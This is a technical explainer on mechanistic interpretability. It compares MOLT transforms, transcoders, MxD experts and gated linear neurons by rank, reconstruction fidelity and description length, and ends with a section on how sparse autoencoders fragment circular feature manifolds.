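$$J(x)=\sum_t\Big[g_t(x)\,U_tV_t+g_t'(x)\,(U_tV_tx)\,e_t^\top\Big].$$

As in a gated MLP layer, the second term is there because a change in $x$ also changes the gate. In the rotation example at $x=(3,1,1)$, the gate's value and slope are both 1, so

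$$J(x)=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1&0\\1&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0&-1\\0&0&3\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1&-1\\1&0&3\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

If $x_3$ rises from 1 to 1.1, this matrix predicts a change of $(-0.1,0.3,0)$, and the MOLT's output does go from $(-1,3,0)$ to $(-1.1,3.3,0)$.

One might expect the gate's slope to add one to the rank for each active transform. It does not, because the contribution of transform $t$ factors as

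$$U_tV_t\big(g_t(x)\,I+g_t'(x)\,x\,e_t^\top\big).$$

Whatever the matrix in brackets is, the product can write only along directions that $U_t$ can write to. Its rank is therefore at most $r_t$. The rank of a sum of matrices is at most the sum of their ranks, and a transform that is switched off contributes nothing, so

$$\text{rank}\,J(x)\le\sum_{t\ \text{active}}r_t.$$

The Jacobian's rank also cannot exceed $d$. If five transforms with ranks 512, 128, 64, 32 and 32 are active, the Jacobian can have rank up to 768, while a transcoder with five active units has a Jacobian of rank at most 5.

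The actual rank can be much lower than this limit. For example, two rank-32 transforms that write to the same 32-dimensional space have a combined rank of at most 32. A transform may also have a few large singular values and many small ones, in which case most of its rank has little effect.

Lindsey and colleagues note that MOLTs resemble the skip transcoder, whose fixed matrix $S$ also avoids the transcoder's rank limit. But $S$ is the same for every input, so only the single-direction units can change a skip transcoder's Jacobian from one input to another. In a MOLT every matrix has a gate, so the difference between the Jacobians at two inputs can have rank as high as the combined ranks of the transforms active on either input. This gives a MOLT more capacity to approximate a layer that performs different operations in different contexts.

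### How the ranks are allocated

The designer of a MOLT must choose each transform's rank before training. In experiments on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues got their best trade-off between reconstruction error and L0 from a mixture of five ranks, in which the number of transforms doubles each time the rank halves. They make a MOLT larger by increasing $N$ and keeping the proportions fixed.

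| Rank | Number of transforms | Combined rank | Parameters, in multiples of $Nd$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | $N$ | $512N$ | 1,025 |
| 256 | $2N$ | $512N$ | 1,026 |
| 128 | $4N$ | $512N$ | 1,028 |
| 64 | $8N$ | $512N$ | 1,032 |
| 32 | $16N$ | $512N$ | 1,040 |
| All | $31N$ | $2{,}560N$ | 5,151 |

The parameter counts leave out the thresholds. A transform of rank $r$ has $(2r+1)d$ parameters: $dr$ in $U_t$, $dr$ in $V_t$ and $d$ in $e_t$. More than half of the transforms have the lowest rank, but the transforms of each of the five ranks together hold about a fifth of the parameters.

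In the transcoders of Dunefsky and colleagues, a unit has $2d$ parameters if one again ignores the bias. The whole MOLT thus costs as much as

$$\frac{5{,}151\,Nd}{2d}\approx 2{,}576N$$

transcoder units. On average, one transform costs as much as 83 units. A transform of rank 512 costs as much as 512.5 of them, and one of rank 32 as much as 32.5.

Limiting the rank of the transforms keeps the parameter count manageable when there are many of them. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, a full matrix has 16.8 million entries, and giving all $31N$ transforms full matrices would take about 25 times as many parameters as the low-rank version. Oldfield and colleagues keep full rank in their MxDs by sharing most parameters between units. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that low rank also encourages transforms with narrower, more interpretable roles, but they say this needs more work.

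Their allocation would not suit a small model. Splitting a $d \times d$ matrix into two factors reduces the number of entries only if the rank is below $d/2$. The smallest GPT-2 has $d = 768$, so the rank would have to be below 384. A transform of rank 512 would have about 786,000 entries, compared with 590,000 for a full matrix. A test on GPT-2 would need lower ranks, and nobody has shown which ones work best there.

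Even for Haiku, the evidence for this particular mixture is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues found that mixed ranks did better than equal ranks with the same total number of parameters, but they had not fully explored the possible allocations. One plausible reason is that contexts differ in how common they are and how much computation they require. This fits the team's observation that higher-rank transforms tend to be active more often. Because of that tendency, the average rank of the active transforms is probably higher than 83, the average over all transforms.

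### Reconstruction of a layer in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The main experiment compared MOLTs with transcoders on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues trained both at several sizes, with matched parameter counts at each size. They increased the number of training steps in proportion to the number of units, so a run with twice the parameters used four times the compute. Their largest transcoders used 1,024 times the compute of the smallest and had about 10 million units.

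The approximate sizes of the surrogates follow from these figures. Since 1,024 is $4^5$, the largest runs had $2^5=32$ times as many parameters and training steps as the smallest. The smallest transcoder therefore had about 310,000 units. A MOLT with the same number of parameters has about 3,800 transforms, and one with as many parameters as the largest transcoder has about 120,000.

MOLTs had much lower reconstruction error than transcoders with the same L0 and number of parameters. Even the smallest MOLTs did better than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. By the estimate above, a few thousand transforms approximated the layer more accurately than 10 million single-direction units.

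The factor of 1,024 is less informative than it sounds because the transcoders' error had almost stopped falling at the largest sizes, while the MOLTs' error had not levelled off. When a curve is nearly flat, even a moderate difference in error corresponds to an enormous difference in compute. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that poor tuning of the transcoders could have caused the flattening, in which case better training might shrink the factor a great deal. The gap in error between surrogates of the same size is better evidence because it does not depend on the shape of the curve, though poor tuning could have widened it too.

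The rank allocation may also have favoured the MOLTs, because the team selected it for its performance on Haiku and then used it in this comparison. An active transform also contains far more parameters than an active transcoder unit, so a MOLT and a transcoder with equal L0 are not necessarily equally complex.

The experiment covers one layer of one model and measures reconstruction error, which can diverge from replacement loss. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a small set of a layer's own neurons, with a learned linear correction, preserved a model's predictions better than transcoders did, despite a much higher reconstruction error. The Haiku result shows that MOLTs can reproduce a layer's output values efficiently, but it does not establish that replacing the layer with a MOLT would better preserve Haiku's behavior.

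Lindsey and colleagues describe many of their results as incomplete and say more work is needed to conclude that MOLTs are strictly preferable to transcoders. However, they suspect that something like a MOLT will be necessary to capture all the variance in a frontier model's MLP layers with reasonable resources. This prediction concerns many layers and larger models, so the Haiku experiment supports it only indirectly.

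### Replications and related evidence

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published replication of the Haiku comparison. Outside researchers could not repeat it exactly because Anthropic has not released the model's weights, but they could run the same comparison on an open model. The tools for this partly exist. The open-source repository *Crosslayer Transcoder* lists MOLT as a finished architecture, and also lists the tanh penalty and measures of replacement accuracy. However, its developers warn that the code is at a very early stage, and its documentation gives no MOLT results.

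Later papers have mostly described MOLT or borrowed from it. Shabalin and Piotrowski use its measure of Jacobian similarity, but apply it to transcoders and neurons. Shi and colleagues summarise MOLT in their survey and repeat that its developers consider it preliminary. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, present it as a shift from extracting features to extracting operations, and say its main limitation is that matrices are hard to analyse. They suggest that a MOLT could represent modular addition with a learned rotation matrix, but cite only the original report and add no experiment.

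Barez and colleagues also group MOLT with methods that make a model interpretable by design. This is misleading for the method as Lindsey and colleagues tested it, because they trained MOLTs to imitate a layer of an already trained model. A MOLT trained this way can misrepresent how the layer works, just as a transcoder can.

The closest independent evidence concerns a related surrogate, the mixture of experts, a layer in which a gate selects a few small networks ("experts") for each input. Boix-Adsera (2025), in *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, asked whether ordinary MLP layers behave like such mixtures. He trained mixtures to copy the middle MLP layers of Pythia-70M, Pythia-410M and a 270-million-parameter Gemma model, using about 4 million activation vectors from Wikipedia text. Each mixture had 10,000 or 100,000 experts, each a single neuron. In some cases on the two larger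 models, the mixtures explained as much variance as a small dense MLP with eight times as many active neurons.

The advantage almost disappeared when Boix-Adsera replaced the real activations with random Gaussian vectors that had the same mean and covariance. This suggests that sparse surrogates work because of structure in a language model's activations, and that the MLP layer's weights are only part of the explanation. The result supports the general idea behind gated surrogates, but it provides little evidence about the value of MOLT's matrices, because each of his experts writes along only one direction.

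His mixtures also included a small dense MLP that was active on every input. For Pythia-70M, 256 active experts left 2.97 percent of the variance unexplained, while 128 active experts plus 128 always-active neurons left 2.28 percent. A MOLT has no such component. One of its transforms could learn to stay active on every input, but it would incur the sparsity penalty each time.

One of Boix-Adsera's theorems complicates the case for high rank. Suppose that every input is a combination of at most $k$ vectors from a dictionary whose vectors are nearly perpendicular, and that the layer computes a linear map $Ax$. Let $\hat v_i$ be the dictionary vectors scaled to length one. If a gate switches on exactly the units for the dictionary vectors present in $x$, their combined output is

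$$\sum_{i\ \text{active}}A\hat v_i\hat v_i^\top x\approx Ax.$$

Each active unit is a rank-one matrix, while $A$ can have full rank. In the simplest case, $A$ is the identity and every input is one of $d$ perpendicular vectors, so one active unit out of $d$ gives exactly the right output. But for Gaussian inputs, he proves that a mixture with equally weighted active experts cannot closely approximate the identity with fewer than $d/2$ active neurons, unless the number of possible combinations of experts is exponentially large in $d$.

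A layer can therefore apply a full-rank map and still be easy to copy with a few rank-one units, if its inputs are sparse enough and the gates identify the right units. However, the copy would respond differently to small input changes. While its gates stay fixed, its Jacobian has rank at most $k$, so a small change perpendicular to all the active dictionary vectors leaves the copy's output unchanged, whereas the identity map preserves every change.

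## Rank-one, low-rank and full-rank units compared

Lindsey and colleagues gave MOLT's transforms ranks between 32 and 512, but a gated unit's rank can be lower or higher. In *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, Schug (2026) built a layer whose units each have rank one. The Mixture of Decoders (MxD) of Oldfield and colleagues gives every unit a full-rank matrix. Both layers perform well, and each unit requires about the same number of parameters in both. A unit's abilities therefore depend only partly on its rank. What else the layer contains and how one counts complexity also matter.

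### Units of rank one

Schug's layer is part of the language model from the start of training, so it is not a surrogate and cannot explain an existing model. The aim is a model that is cheaper to train and easier to read in the first place. One channel of the layer computes

$$f(x)=\sum_{i\in S(x)} g_i(x)\,(w_i\cdot x)\,u_i.$$

Here $S(x)$ is the set of the $k$ neurons with the highest gate scores $g_i(x)$, and $w_i$ and $u_i$ are the input and output weight vectors of neuron $i$. Schug sets $k=8$ and, in the main experiments, sums 16 channels, each with its own neurons, so each token activates 128 neurons. With the gates held fixed, the layer applies a matrix of rank at most 128.

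Scoring every neuron separately would take more compute than running the few that are selected. The layer instead computes two short lists of scores. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of entries, one from each list, and its score is their sum. A channel with 5,776 neurons therefore needs only two lists of 76 scores. Xu Owen He's *Mixture of A Million Experts* (2024) already combined this method with single-neuron experts, but those neurons had an activation function.

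Schug removed the activation function, which is why the units are called gated linear neurons. The layer is still nonlinear, and the source of nonlinearity Schug emphasises is that different inputs select different neurons. The gate score is another source. It is a linear function of $x$, so each active neuron multiplies two linear functions of the input, and doubling $x$ would quadruple the output as long as the same neurons stay active.

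In models with 1.2 billion parameters, putting an activation function back raised test perplexity from 18.19 to 20.64 with Swish (the function inside SwiGLU), 20.84 with GELU and 21.09 with ReLU. A plausible reason is that ReLU outputs zero for a selected neuron whenever $w_i\cdot x$ is negative, which wastes one of the eight places. The order of the results fits this, since Swish lets through the most negative signal of the three. Schug tested this at only one compute budget.

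Schug found the layer competitive with ordinary MLPs, SwiGLU layers and two kinds of mixture of experts at equal training compute, but it has far more neurons. By Schug's scaling rule, each layer of the 1.2-billion-parameter model has about 92,000, whereas a SwiGLU layer for a residual stream of the same width has 1,536. A language model can evidently work with a map of rank 128 or less at each token if it is trained that way and has a very large number of neurons to choose from. This does not mean that a rank-128 surrogate could copy a layer trained without the rank restriction.

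### What the gates of linear neurons reveal

The gate values determine the matrix that the layer applies, so Schug compared these matrices by comparing their gate values. The comparison used a four-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

Schug recorded the gates on 128 unseen stories and projected them onto a plane. They formed clusters, some of which matched the meaning of the input tokens: punctuation marks had their own groups, the tenses of "to be" lay together, and characters' names lay near pronouns. Other clusters had no such explanation. The router's design also makes some grouping likely, because neurons that share an entry in one of the two score lists tend to fire together.

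Schug then looked up the nearest neighbours of individual gate vectors. For "dog" in a sentence about a big dog named Max, the neighbours included the gates for a bunny, a kitten and a mouse in other stories. For "Max", they were mostly the gates for other names. The neighbours of "wore" were distant and had no apparent connection to it.

Four of the ten neighbours of "big" are duplicates, not examples of reuse. They come from stories in which the same words, "there was a big", lead up to it. A model that reads from left to right computes the same vectors after the same words, so their distance is zero up to rounding. Most of the neighbours of "dog" come from sentences that introduce a character, and one of those characters is a robot, so the layer may be responding to the introduction of a character more than to animals.

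A causal test used facts that recur in the stories, such as that the turtle was slow. Schug ran the model on a prompt like "The turtle was" and replaced its gates with those from a prompt about a different noun. If $m$ is the logit of the original adjective minus the logit of the other noun's adjective, the effect of this patch is

$$\frac{m(\text{patched})-m(\text{original})}{m(\text{other prompt})-m(\text{original})}.$$

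The patching effect is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if the model behaves as it does on the other prompt. The effects were moderate. They were larger at the noun than at the last word, and much larger when Schug patched all four layers rather than one. The gates thus carry some of the information about which fact to recall, but a good deal of it is carried elsewhere. Schug suggests that the embeddings carry some of it.

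### Gated MLP neurons as rank-one experts

Each neuron in an ordinary gated MLP layer works like a rank-one transform without a threshold, so Oldfield and colleagues describe the layer as a mixture of rank-one linear experts, one per neuron.

In a normal layer, nearly all these experts are active on every input, so their sum can have full rank. If only $k$ of them remain, the rank of the effective map falls to $k$. Schug's layer is built with this limit, while Shabalin and Piotrowski impose it on a finished model. They split each neuron by the sign of its activation and keep the top $k$ of the resulting units. Each unit they keep acts roughly as if it had one input direction and one output direction.

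Oldfield and colleagues conclude that making the gates sparse and non-negative, and giving each expert a full-rank matrix, would turn a gated layer into what they want.

### Units of full rank

An MxD first computes a dense hidden layer $h(x)=\phi(W_{\text{enc}}x)$ that is as wide as the original's and has the same activation function. For models with gated MLP layers, $h(x)$ has the gated form. A second set of gates $a_n(x)$, of which only the $K$ largest are kept, then mixes $N$ linear experts:

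$$\text{MxD}(x)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}a_n(x)\,W_n^\top h(x),\qquad W_n=D\,\text{diag}(\mathbf c_n).$$

All experts share $D$, an $H\times d$ matrix, where $H$ is the number of neurons in the hidden layer and $d$ is the number of dimensions in the stream. Expert $n$'s own parameters are the $d$ numbers in the vector $\mathbf c_n$ and the $d$ numbers that define its gate. The factorisation is named after the Hadamard product, written $\odot$. Oldfield and colleagues used 86,015 experts for one layer of Llama 3.2 3B. That layer had 604 million parameters, but would have needed 2.16 trillion without the factorisation.

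Every expert has the same rank as $D$ if $\mathbf c_n$ has no zeros. Multiplying $D$ by another matrix cannot raise its rank, so $\text{rank}(W_n)\le\text{rank}(D)$. Without zeros in $\mathbf c_n$, $\text{diag}(\mathbf c_n)$ is invertible and $D=W_n\,\text{diag}(\mathbf c_n)^{-1}$, so by the same rule $\text{rank}(D)\le\text{rank}(W_n)$. In the trained surrogates, the experts' measured rank averaged 99 percent of the maximum. This confirms the lemma but doesn't show that the experts need so many dimensions, since a matrix can have full rank even if most of its singular values are tiny.

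The factorisation also makes the layer cheap to run. Since $W_n^\top h=\mathbf c_n\odot(D^\top h)$, the shared part comes out of the sum:

$$\text{MxD}(x)=\Big(\sum_n a_n(x)\,\mathbf c_n\Big)\odot\big(D^\top h(x)\big).$$

The right-hand factor is the output of an ordinary dense MLP, and the left-hand factor is a sparse mixture of scaling vectors. The experts, alone or together, only stretch, shrink or flip the coordinates of the dense MLP's output.

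This restriction is severe. Suppose that the dense part outputs $(y_1,y_2)$. An expert with $\mathbf c=(1,-1)$ turns this into $(y_1,-y_2)$, but no expert can turn it into $(-y_2,y_1)$, because that moves information from one coordinate to another. If a layer leaves a plane unchanged in one context and rotates it by 90 degrees in another, the MxD's hidden neurons have to switch between the two maps, whereas two MOLT transforms could switch using their gates. McCann's results on residual streams suggest that the choice of coordinates is also somewhat arbitrary.

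A MOLT transform is linear in the layer's input, so without the gates the surrogate would be a fixed linear map. An MxD expert is instead linear in $h(x)$, a nonlinear function of the input, so without the gates the surrogate would be an MLP.

| Unit | Contribution when active | Rank of its matrix | Own parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder unit | $z_i(x)\,d_i$ | 1 | $2d$ |
| Gated linear neuron | $g_i(x)\,(w_i\cdot x)\,u_i$ | 1 | $2d$ |
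| MOLT transform | $g_t(x)\,U_tV_t\,x$ | up to $r_t$ | $(2r_t+1)d$ |
| MxD expert | $a_n(x)\,W_n^\top h(x)$ | up to $d$ | $2d$ |

The counts leave out biases, the parameters that Schug's neurons share for their gate scores, and the MxD's dense layer.

### How well MxDs copy a layer

Oldfield and colleagues tested MxDs on GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Llama 3.2 3B. They trained 108 surrogates, including transcoders and skip transcoders for comparison, each on 480 million tokens of web text. They chose the number of experts so that an MxD had as many parameters as the transcoder, which for GPT-2 meant 21,490 experts compared with 24,576 transcoder units.

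The MxDs also had lower replacement loss on a second set of layers, at least at small $K$. Their reconstruction error at the smallest $K$ was up to ten times lower than the transcoders'. Unlike the transcoders, the MxDs lost hardly any accuracy as $K$ fell.

In another test, the models continued 512 short prompts by 32 tokens, and the researchers measured how long each continuation stayed identical to the original model's. The test is harsh because one changed word alters everything after it. MxDs matched the original for much longer than the alternatives did. The paper prints the start of the continuations for the first eight prompts. With Pythia-410M, the MxD matched the original throughout the printed text in seven cases, the transcoder in three and the skip transcoder in one. With GPT-2, the counts were four, none and one.

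The dense layer probably accounts for much of this accuracy. In the MxD for GPT-2, the encoder and $D$ together have 4.7 million parameters, as many as the weight matrices of the MLP layer that the MxD is meant to explain. If the mixture of scaling vectors were all ones on every input, the MxD would have exactly the form of the original layer, so training could in principle reach zero error with experts that do nothing. The MxD has to learn its dense layer from data, because training starts from a random encoder and a $D$ of zeros, but the training objective does not penalize it for doing so.

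One of the paper's ablations supports this. For Llama, an MxD with a gated Swish encoder like the original layer's had nearly ten times less error than one with a plain MLP encoder. That difference is about as large as the biggest gap between MxDs and transcoders. A more direct control would be to train the dense part without the experts and measure the remaining error.

Training also tended to produce a shared expert active on every token. Oldfield and colleagues consider this expert useful because it performs a common transformation and lets the other $K-1$ experts specialise. They compare it to the fixed matrix of a skip transcoder. Varying $K$ at random between 16 and 48 during training largely removed the shared expert, with little loss of accuracy.

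### Whether the experts mean anything

Accurate surrogates are useful for interpretability only if their units are readable. Oldfield and colleagues tested readability with probes and steering, using surrogates with $K=32$.

A probe here is a classifier that predicts a property of the text from the activity of a single unit. On 24 tasks about whole passages, such as identifying the topic of a news article or the language of a text, probes on the best MxD expert did about as well as probes on the best transcoder unit. On ten tasks about people's surnames, such as predicting the person's occupation, the MxD probes did slightly worse on average.

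To test steering, the researchers strengthened the first 100 units of each surrogate, one at a time, and had the model write ten continuations of the prompt "Let's talk about" for each unit. Two language models rated whether the ten texts shared a theme and whether they were fluent. MxDs and transcoders scored similarly. The comparison is rough because the method adds $100\,d_i$ for a transcoder unit and $100\,W_n^\top h(x)$ for an expert, and these vectors can differ greatly in length.

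The probes test only the gates. When an MxD expert's gate opens on sports news, having a full-rank matrix does not make the expert easier to understand, because it responds by rescaling hundreds of coordinates of a dense output. Steering shows that this rescaling can have a recognisable effect when greatly amplified, but does not show what the expert contributes at its normal strength.

### The disagreement over rank

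Oldfield and colleagues, who developed MxD, argue that the most faithful copies of an MLP layer need full-rank units, whereas Lindsey and colleagues, who developed MOLT, suspect that low rank makes transforms easier to interpret.

The evidence for full rank comes from a test with a different layer, the µMoE. It first appeared in *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024), an earlier paper by Oldfield and others. In the version used for the test, the layer computes

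$$\sum_{r=1}^{R}\Big(\sum_n a_n(x)\,q_{nr}\Big)\,(p_r\cdot h(x))\,u_r.$$

All experts share the vectors $p_r$ and $u_r$. Only the weights $q_{nr}$ are specific to expert $n$. They determine how much it uses each of the $R$ pairs, so its matrix has rank at most $R$. Oldfield and colleagues trained such layers with different values of $R$ and $K=32$, and adjusted the number of experts to keep the parameter count constant. Replacement loss was low when $R$ was close to the width of the stream and rose markedly as $R$ fell. Even the lower-rank versions did far better than transcoders.

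This is good evidence about µMoE layers, but $R$ limits the range of the layer's outputs as well as the rank of each expert. Whatever the input, and however many experts are active, the output is a linear combination of the same $R$ vectors $u_r$. With $R=192$ in a stream of 768 dimensions, the outputs span at most a quarter of the dimensions. Adding experts doesn't change this, because they all use the same vectors.

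In a MOLT, each transform has its own $U_t$ and $V_t$, so reducing the rank of one doesn't change the others. Suppose a layer writes along $(1,0,0)$ in one context and along $(0,1,0)$ in another. Two rank-one transforms can reproduce this, but a µMoE with $R=1$ cannot, because both its experts must write along the same direction, $u_1$. Several active low-rank transforms can also add up to a high-rank map, whereas any sum of µMoE experts has rank at most $R$. This suggests that a surrogate must be able to write to most of the output space, which a MOLT with many low-rank transforms can do.

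The test also measured only fidelity. Lindsey and colleagues' suspicion is about how narrow a transform's role is, so it could be right even if low rank reduces accuracy somewhat. They have little evidence for it so far. They report that the inputs that activate high-rank transforms look about as interpretable as those that activate the others, which is some reason to doubt it.

The 2024 paper had defended the use of low rank. A GPT-2 model and an image classifier trained with µMoE layers in place of all MLPs showed no significant loss of performance. Removing the smaller half of the singular values from every MLP weight matrix in a trained image classifier also hardly changed its accuracy. These findings are compatible with the later ones. A model that trains with low-rank layers can adapt its other parts to them, whereas a surrogate has to match a function that is already fixed. Half of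 full rank is also still high compared with the rank of MOLT's smallest transforms, which is 32.

A better test would be to train MOLTs with the same total number of parameters but different ranks, and compare both their error and how well people can predict what the transforms do. Lindsey and colleagues' comparison, in which mixed ranks beat equal ranks, is the closest to this, but it covers only error.

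### Whether equal L0 is a fair comparison

Both teams compare their surrogates with transcoders at equal L0. If L0 is meant to measure how much there is to understand on a given input, this comparison favors the MOLT, because a rank-512 transform counts as one unit but has about as many parameters as 512 transcoder units.

The size of the effect depends on whether one counts active units or active parameters. For example, a MOLT might have ten active transforms: one each of rank 512, 256 and 128, two of rank 64 and five of rank 32. Their ranks add up to 1,184, so they contain $(2\times1{,}184+10)d=2{,}378d$ parameters, whereas ten transcoder units contain $20d$. A transcoder with as many active parameters as the MOLT would have 1,189 active units, too many for most researchers to call it sparse.

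MxDs have the same problem in another form. Each MxD expert has only $2d$ parameters of its own, so 32 experts add as many parameters as 32 transcoder units. But the dense layer is active on every input, and for GPT-2 it is as large as 3,072 transcoder units, so an MxD with $K=32$ has the equivalent of 3,104 active units.

Active parameters are a crude measure, since they ignore the effort of finding out which units are active. Description length, the number of bits needed to convey an explanation, takes this into account. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply it to SAEs. Imagine that a sender wants to transmit an activation vector to a receiver who already has the SAE's decoder. For each active unit, the sender must give its index and its activation. With $D$ units in the dictionary and $B$ bits per activation, this takes at most about

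$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 D)\ \text{bits}.$$

An SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 units, 65 of them active, takes 1,405 bits to describe an input at 7 bits per activation. Sending the input's 768 coordinates directly would take 5,376 bits.

The formula shows why the lowest L0 isn't always best. In the extreme case, a dictionary has one unit for every possible text of 128 tokens, so L0 is 1. The index alone then takes about 2,000 bits, more than the whole message from the ordinary SAE. (The paper gives 13,993 bits, but it multiplies the two bracketed terms, which the formula adds.) Ayonrinde and colleagues saw this effect when they compared SAEs with the same error on images of handwritten digits. The sparsest had units that resembled entire digits from the dataset, while the one with the shortest description had units for pen strokes, which many digits share.

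A transform needs a formula that includes rank. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, derive one for a method that splits a network's weights into components. If $C$ is the number of components and $\alpha$ the number of bits per value, the cost on one input is

$$\log_2(C)\times(\text{active components})+\alpha\times(\text{total rank of the active components}).$$

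A receiver who has all of a MOLT's matrices $U_t$ but doesn't know the input needs the $r_t$ numbers in $g_t(x)V_tx$ to compute the output of transform $t$. For a transcoder unit, the receiver needs only one number.

In the Haiku experiment, the smallest transform surrogate has an estimated size of about 3,800 transforms, and the smallest transcoder about 310,000 units. At these sizes, an index takes 11.9 bits for a transform and 18.2 bits for a transcoder unit. Each value is assumed to take 8 bits.

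| Measure | MOLT, 10 active transforms | Transcoder, 10 active units | Active transcoder units at the MOLT's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Active parameters | $2{,}378d$ | $20d$ | 1,189 |
| Bits, input unknown | 9,591 | 262 | about 365 |
| Bits, input known | 199 | 262 | about 8 |

By description length, a fair baseline for this MOLT would be a transcoder with about 365 active units. Nobody has published that comparison, so it is unclear how much of MOLT's advantage on Haiku would remain. Sending the layer's output directly takes $8d$ bits. Once the total active rank reaches $d$, the MOLT's message is longer than that, so the transforms no longer compress the output. An MxD's message is always longer, because the receiver needs the $d$ numbers of $D^\top h(x)$ as well as the gates.

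The last row of the table assumes that the receiver knows the input, and counts only the index and gate value of each active unit. It measures the length of the list a researcher wants when tracing a computation, which shows which units took part and how strongly, although a receiver with the input and all the weights would need no message. The MOLT needs a slightly shorter message than the transcoder because it has fewer units to choose from. A known input is arguably the relevant case, since Lindsey and colleagues intend transforms for use with an SAE that describes the input.

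### When a large unit is worth its cost

Description length also gives a rule for when to merge small units into a larger one. Braun and colleagues point out that two rank-one units that always fire together take fewer bits to describe as a single rank-two unit, because it needs one index instead of two. If one sometimes fires without the other, the merged unit wastes bits on the part that isn't needed.

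For a unit made of $r$ rank-one pieces, let $f$ be the average share of its activations on which a given piece is really needed. Merging shortens the description if

$$f>\frac{\alpha+\log_2(C)/r}{\alpha+\log_2(C)}.$$

With 8 bits per value and 18.2 bits per index, the threshold is 65 percent for two pieces, 33 percent for 32 and 31 percent for 512. A transform of rank 512 therefore takes no more bits than separate pieces would if an average input that activates it needs at least 157 of its 512 pieces. Lindsey and colleagues don't report how many pieces an average input needs, but one could estimate it from how the transform's output spreads over its singular directions on real inputs.

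MOLT's training does not enforce this rule. In the simplest case, its L1 penalty grows only with the square root of the rank, so it penalises high rank less than a penalty based on description length would. Braun and colleagues' method is closer to the rule because it penalises the singular values of the active components as a proxy for their rank, but they have demonstrated it only on toy models.

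The main defense of MOLT is that readers have to understand units, not parameters. The identity map has full rank and $d^2$ entries, yet one can explain it in three words. A rotation of many planes by the same angle is also a single idea. Such maps are as complex as a table of unrelated associations if complexity is measured by parameter count or rank.

Ayonrinde and colleagues provide some support for this reply. They argue that an explanation must be not only short but also independently additive, meaning that the explanation of several active units together should be the sum of the explanations of each. Otherwise, a reader would have to study combinations of units, and even 1,000 units form almost half a million pairs. They allow a unit to be a subspace of several dimensions, as long as one can understand it without reference to the others. A MOLT meets this condition for a given input,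 since its output is the sum of its transforms' contributions. The contributions of an MxD's experts also add up, but each depends on thousands of dense hidden neurons that remain unexplained in the surrogate.

The reply works only for transforms that have a simple description. A rank-512 matrix that stores 512 unrelated associations is as hard to understand as 512 transcoder units, and probably harder, because its weights don't show how to separate the associations. This matrix and a rotation are equally simple under L0 and equally complex under rank-based measures, so a researcher has to examine what each matrix does to tell them apart.

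## How single-direction features break up curved representations

Lindsey and colleagues designed MOLT partly because they thought single directions break geometric computations into pieces. Researchers have since also found good evidence that language models' activation vectors place many quantities on curves, and that SAEs usually spread each curve over more units than its geometry requires.

### Directions, subspaces and manifolds

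A single-direction feature can vary only in strength. A subspace, such as a plane, allows more variation because it contains every combination of several directions. A feature manifold is a curve or surface, usually inside a small subspace, along which a model represents a varying quantity.

The standard example is the days of the week, which lie roughly on a circle in calendar order in models such as Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In an idealised version, day $t$ (from 0 to 6) has the coordinates

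$$\big(\cos(2\pi t/7),\ \sin(2\pi t/7)\big).$$

The circle is a one-dimensional manifold, because one number, the angle, fixes a position on it, but it spans a two-dimensional plane. A single direction cannot describe the circle. For example, the first coordinate is the same for days 1 and 6. The whole plane is too loose a description, because most points in it correspond to no day.

The position on the circle affects the model's output. When Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, 2026) gradually moved activations in Llama-3.1-8B from the average "Wednesday" vector to the average "Thursday" vector, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly. They admit that calling these curves "manifolds" is partly a hope, since nobody has shown that they meet the strict mathematical definition.

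### Two ways to cover a circle

Suppose an SAE has to reconstruct points on a circle of radius 1. Its activations cannot be negative, so one exact solution uses four unit vectors, pointing right, left, up and down. At most two of them are active at a time. The sum of their activations, and so the L1 penalty, averages $4/\pi\approx1.27$ around the circle.

The SAE could instead use $n$ evenly spaced directions, with only the nearest two active. The reconstruction is still exact, but the average sum falls to $\tan(\pi/n)/(\pi/n)$. If only the nearest unit may be active, the reconstruction has an error, which also shrinks as $n$ grows:

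| Directions | Average sum of activations (two active, no error) | Average squared error (one active) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.273 | 0.182 |
| 8 | 1.055 | 0.050 |
| 24 | 1.006 | 0.006 |

An L1 penalty therefore favours many narrow features, even though four directions already reconstruct the circle perfectly. Adding more features soon lowers the penalty only slightly, because the sum can never fall below 1.

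*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves a general version of this result. Let $\lambda$ be the weight of the L1 penalty, added to half the squared error. With two perpendicular directions, the best activations are each too small by $\lambda$, because a slight shortfall reduces the penalty more than it increases the error. If both coordinates of a point are positive, the reconstruction therefore misses it by $(\lambda,\lambda)$, whose dot product with the diagonal unit vector is $\sqrt2\,\lambda$. Slightly activating a unit with that diagonal direction reduces the error term at a rate of $\sqrt2\,\lambda$ per unit of activation and adds only $\lambda$ to the penalty, so the loss falls. The proof doesn't cover SAEs that keep the $k$ largest activations and have no L1 penalty.

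A second theorem applies when a feature spans $d$ dimensions and the SAE can use at most $k<d$ active units to represent it. The number of directions needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ then grows at least as fast as $(1/\varepsilon)^{(d-k)/k}$. With one active unit, halving the error doubles this lower bound for a circle ($d=2$) and multiplies it by 32 for a six-dimensional feature ($d=6$).

Trained SAEs only partly follow the theory. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. As they added units, up to dozens, each unit fired on a shorter arc and the loss kept falling slightly. But when they let the points' distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, adding units beyond about $2d$, which is four for a circle, no longer reduced the loss.

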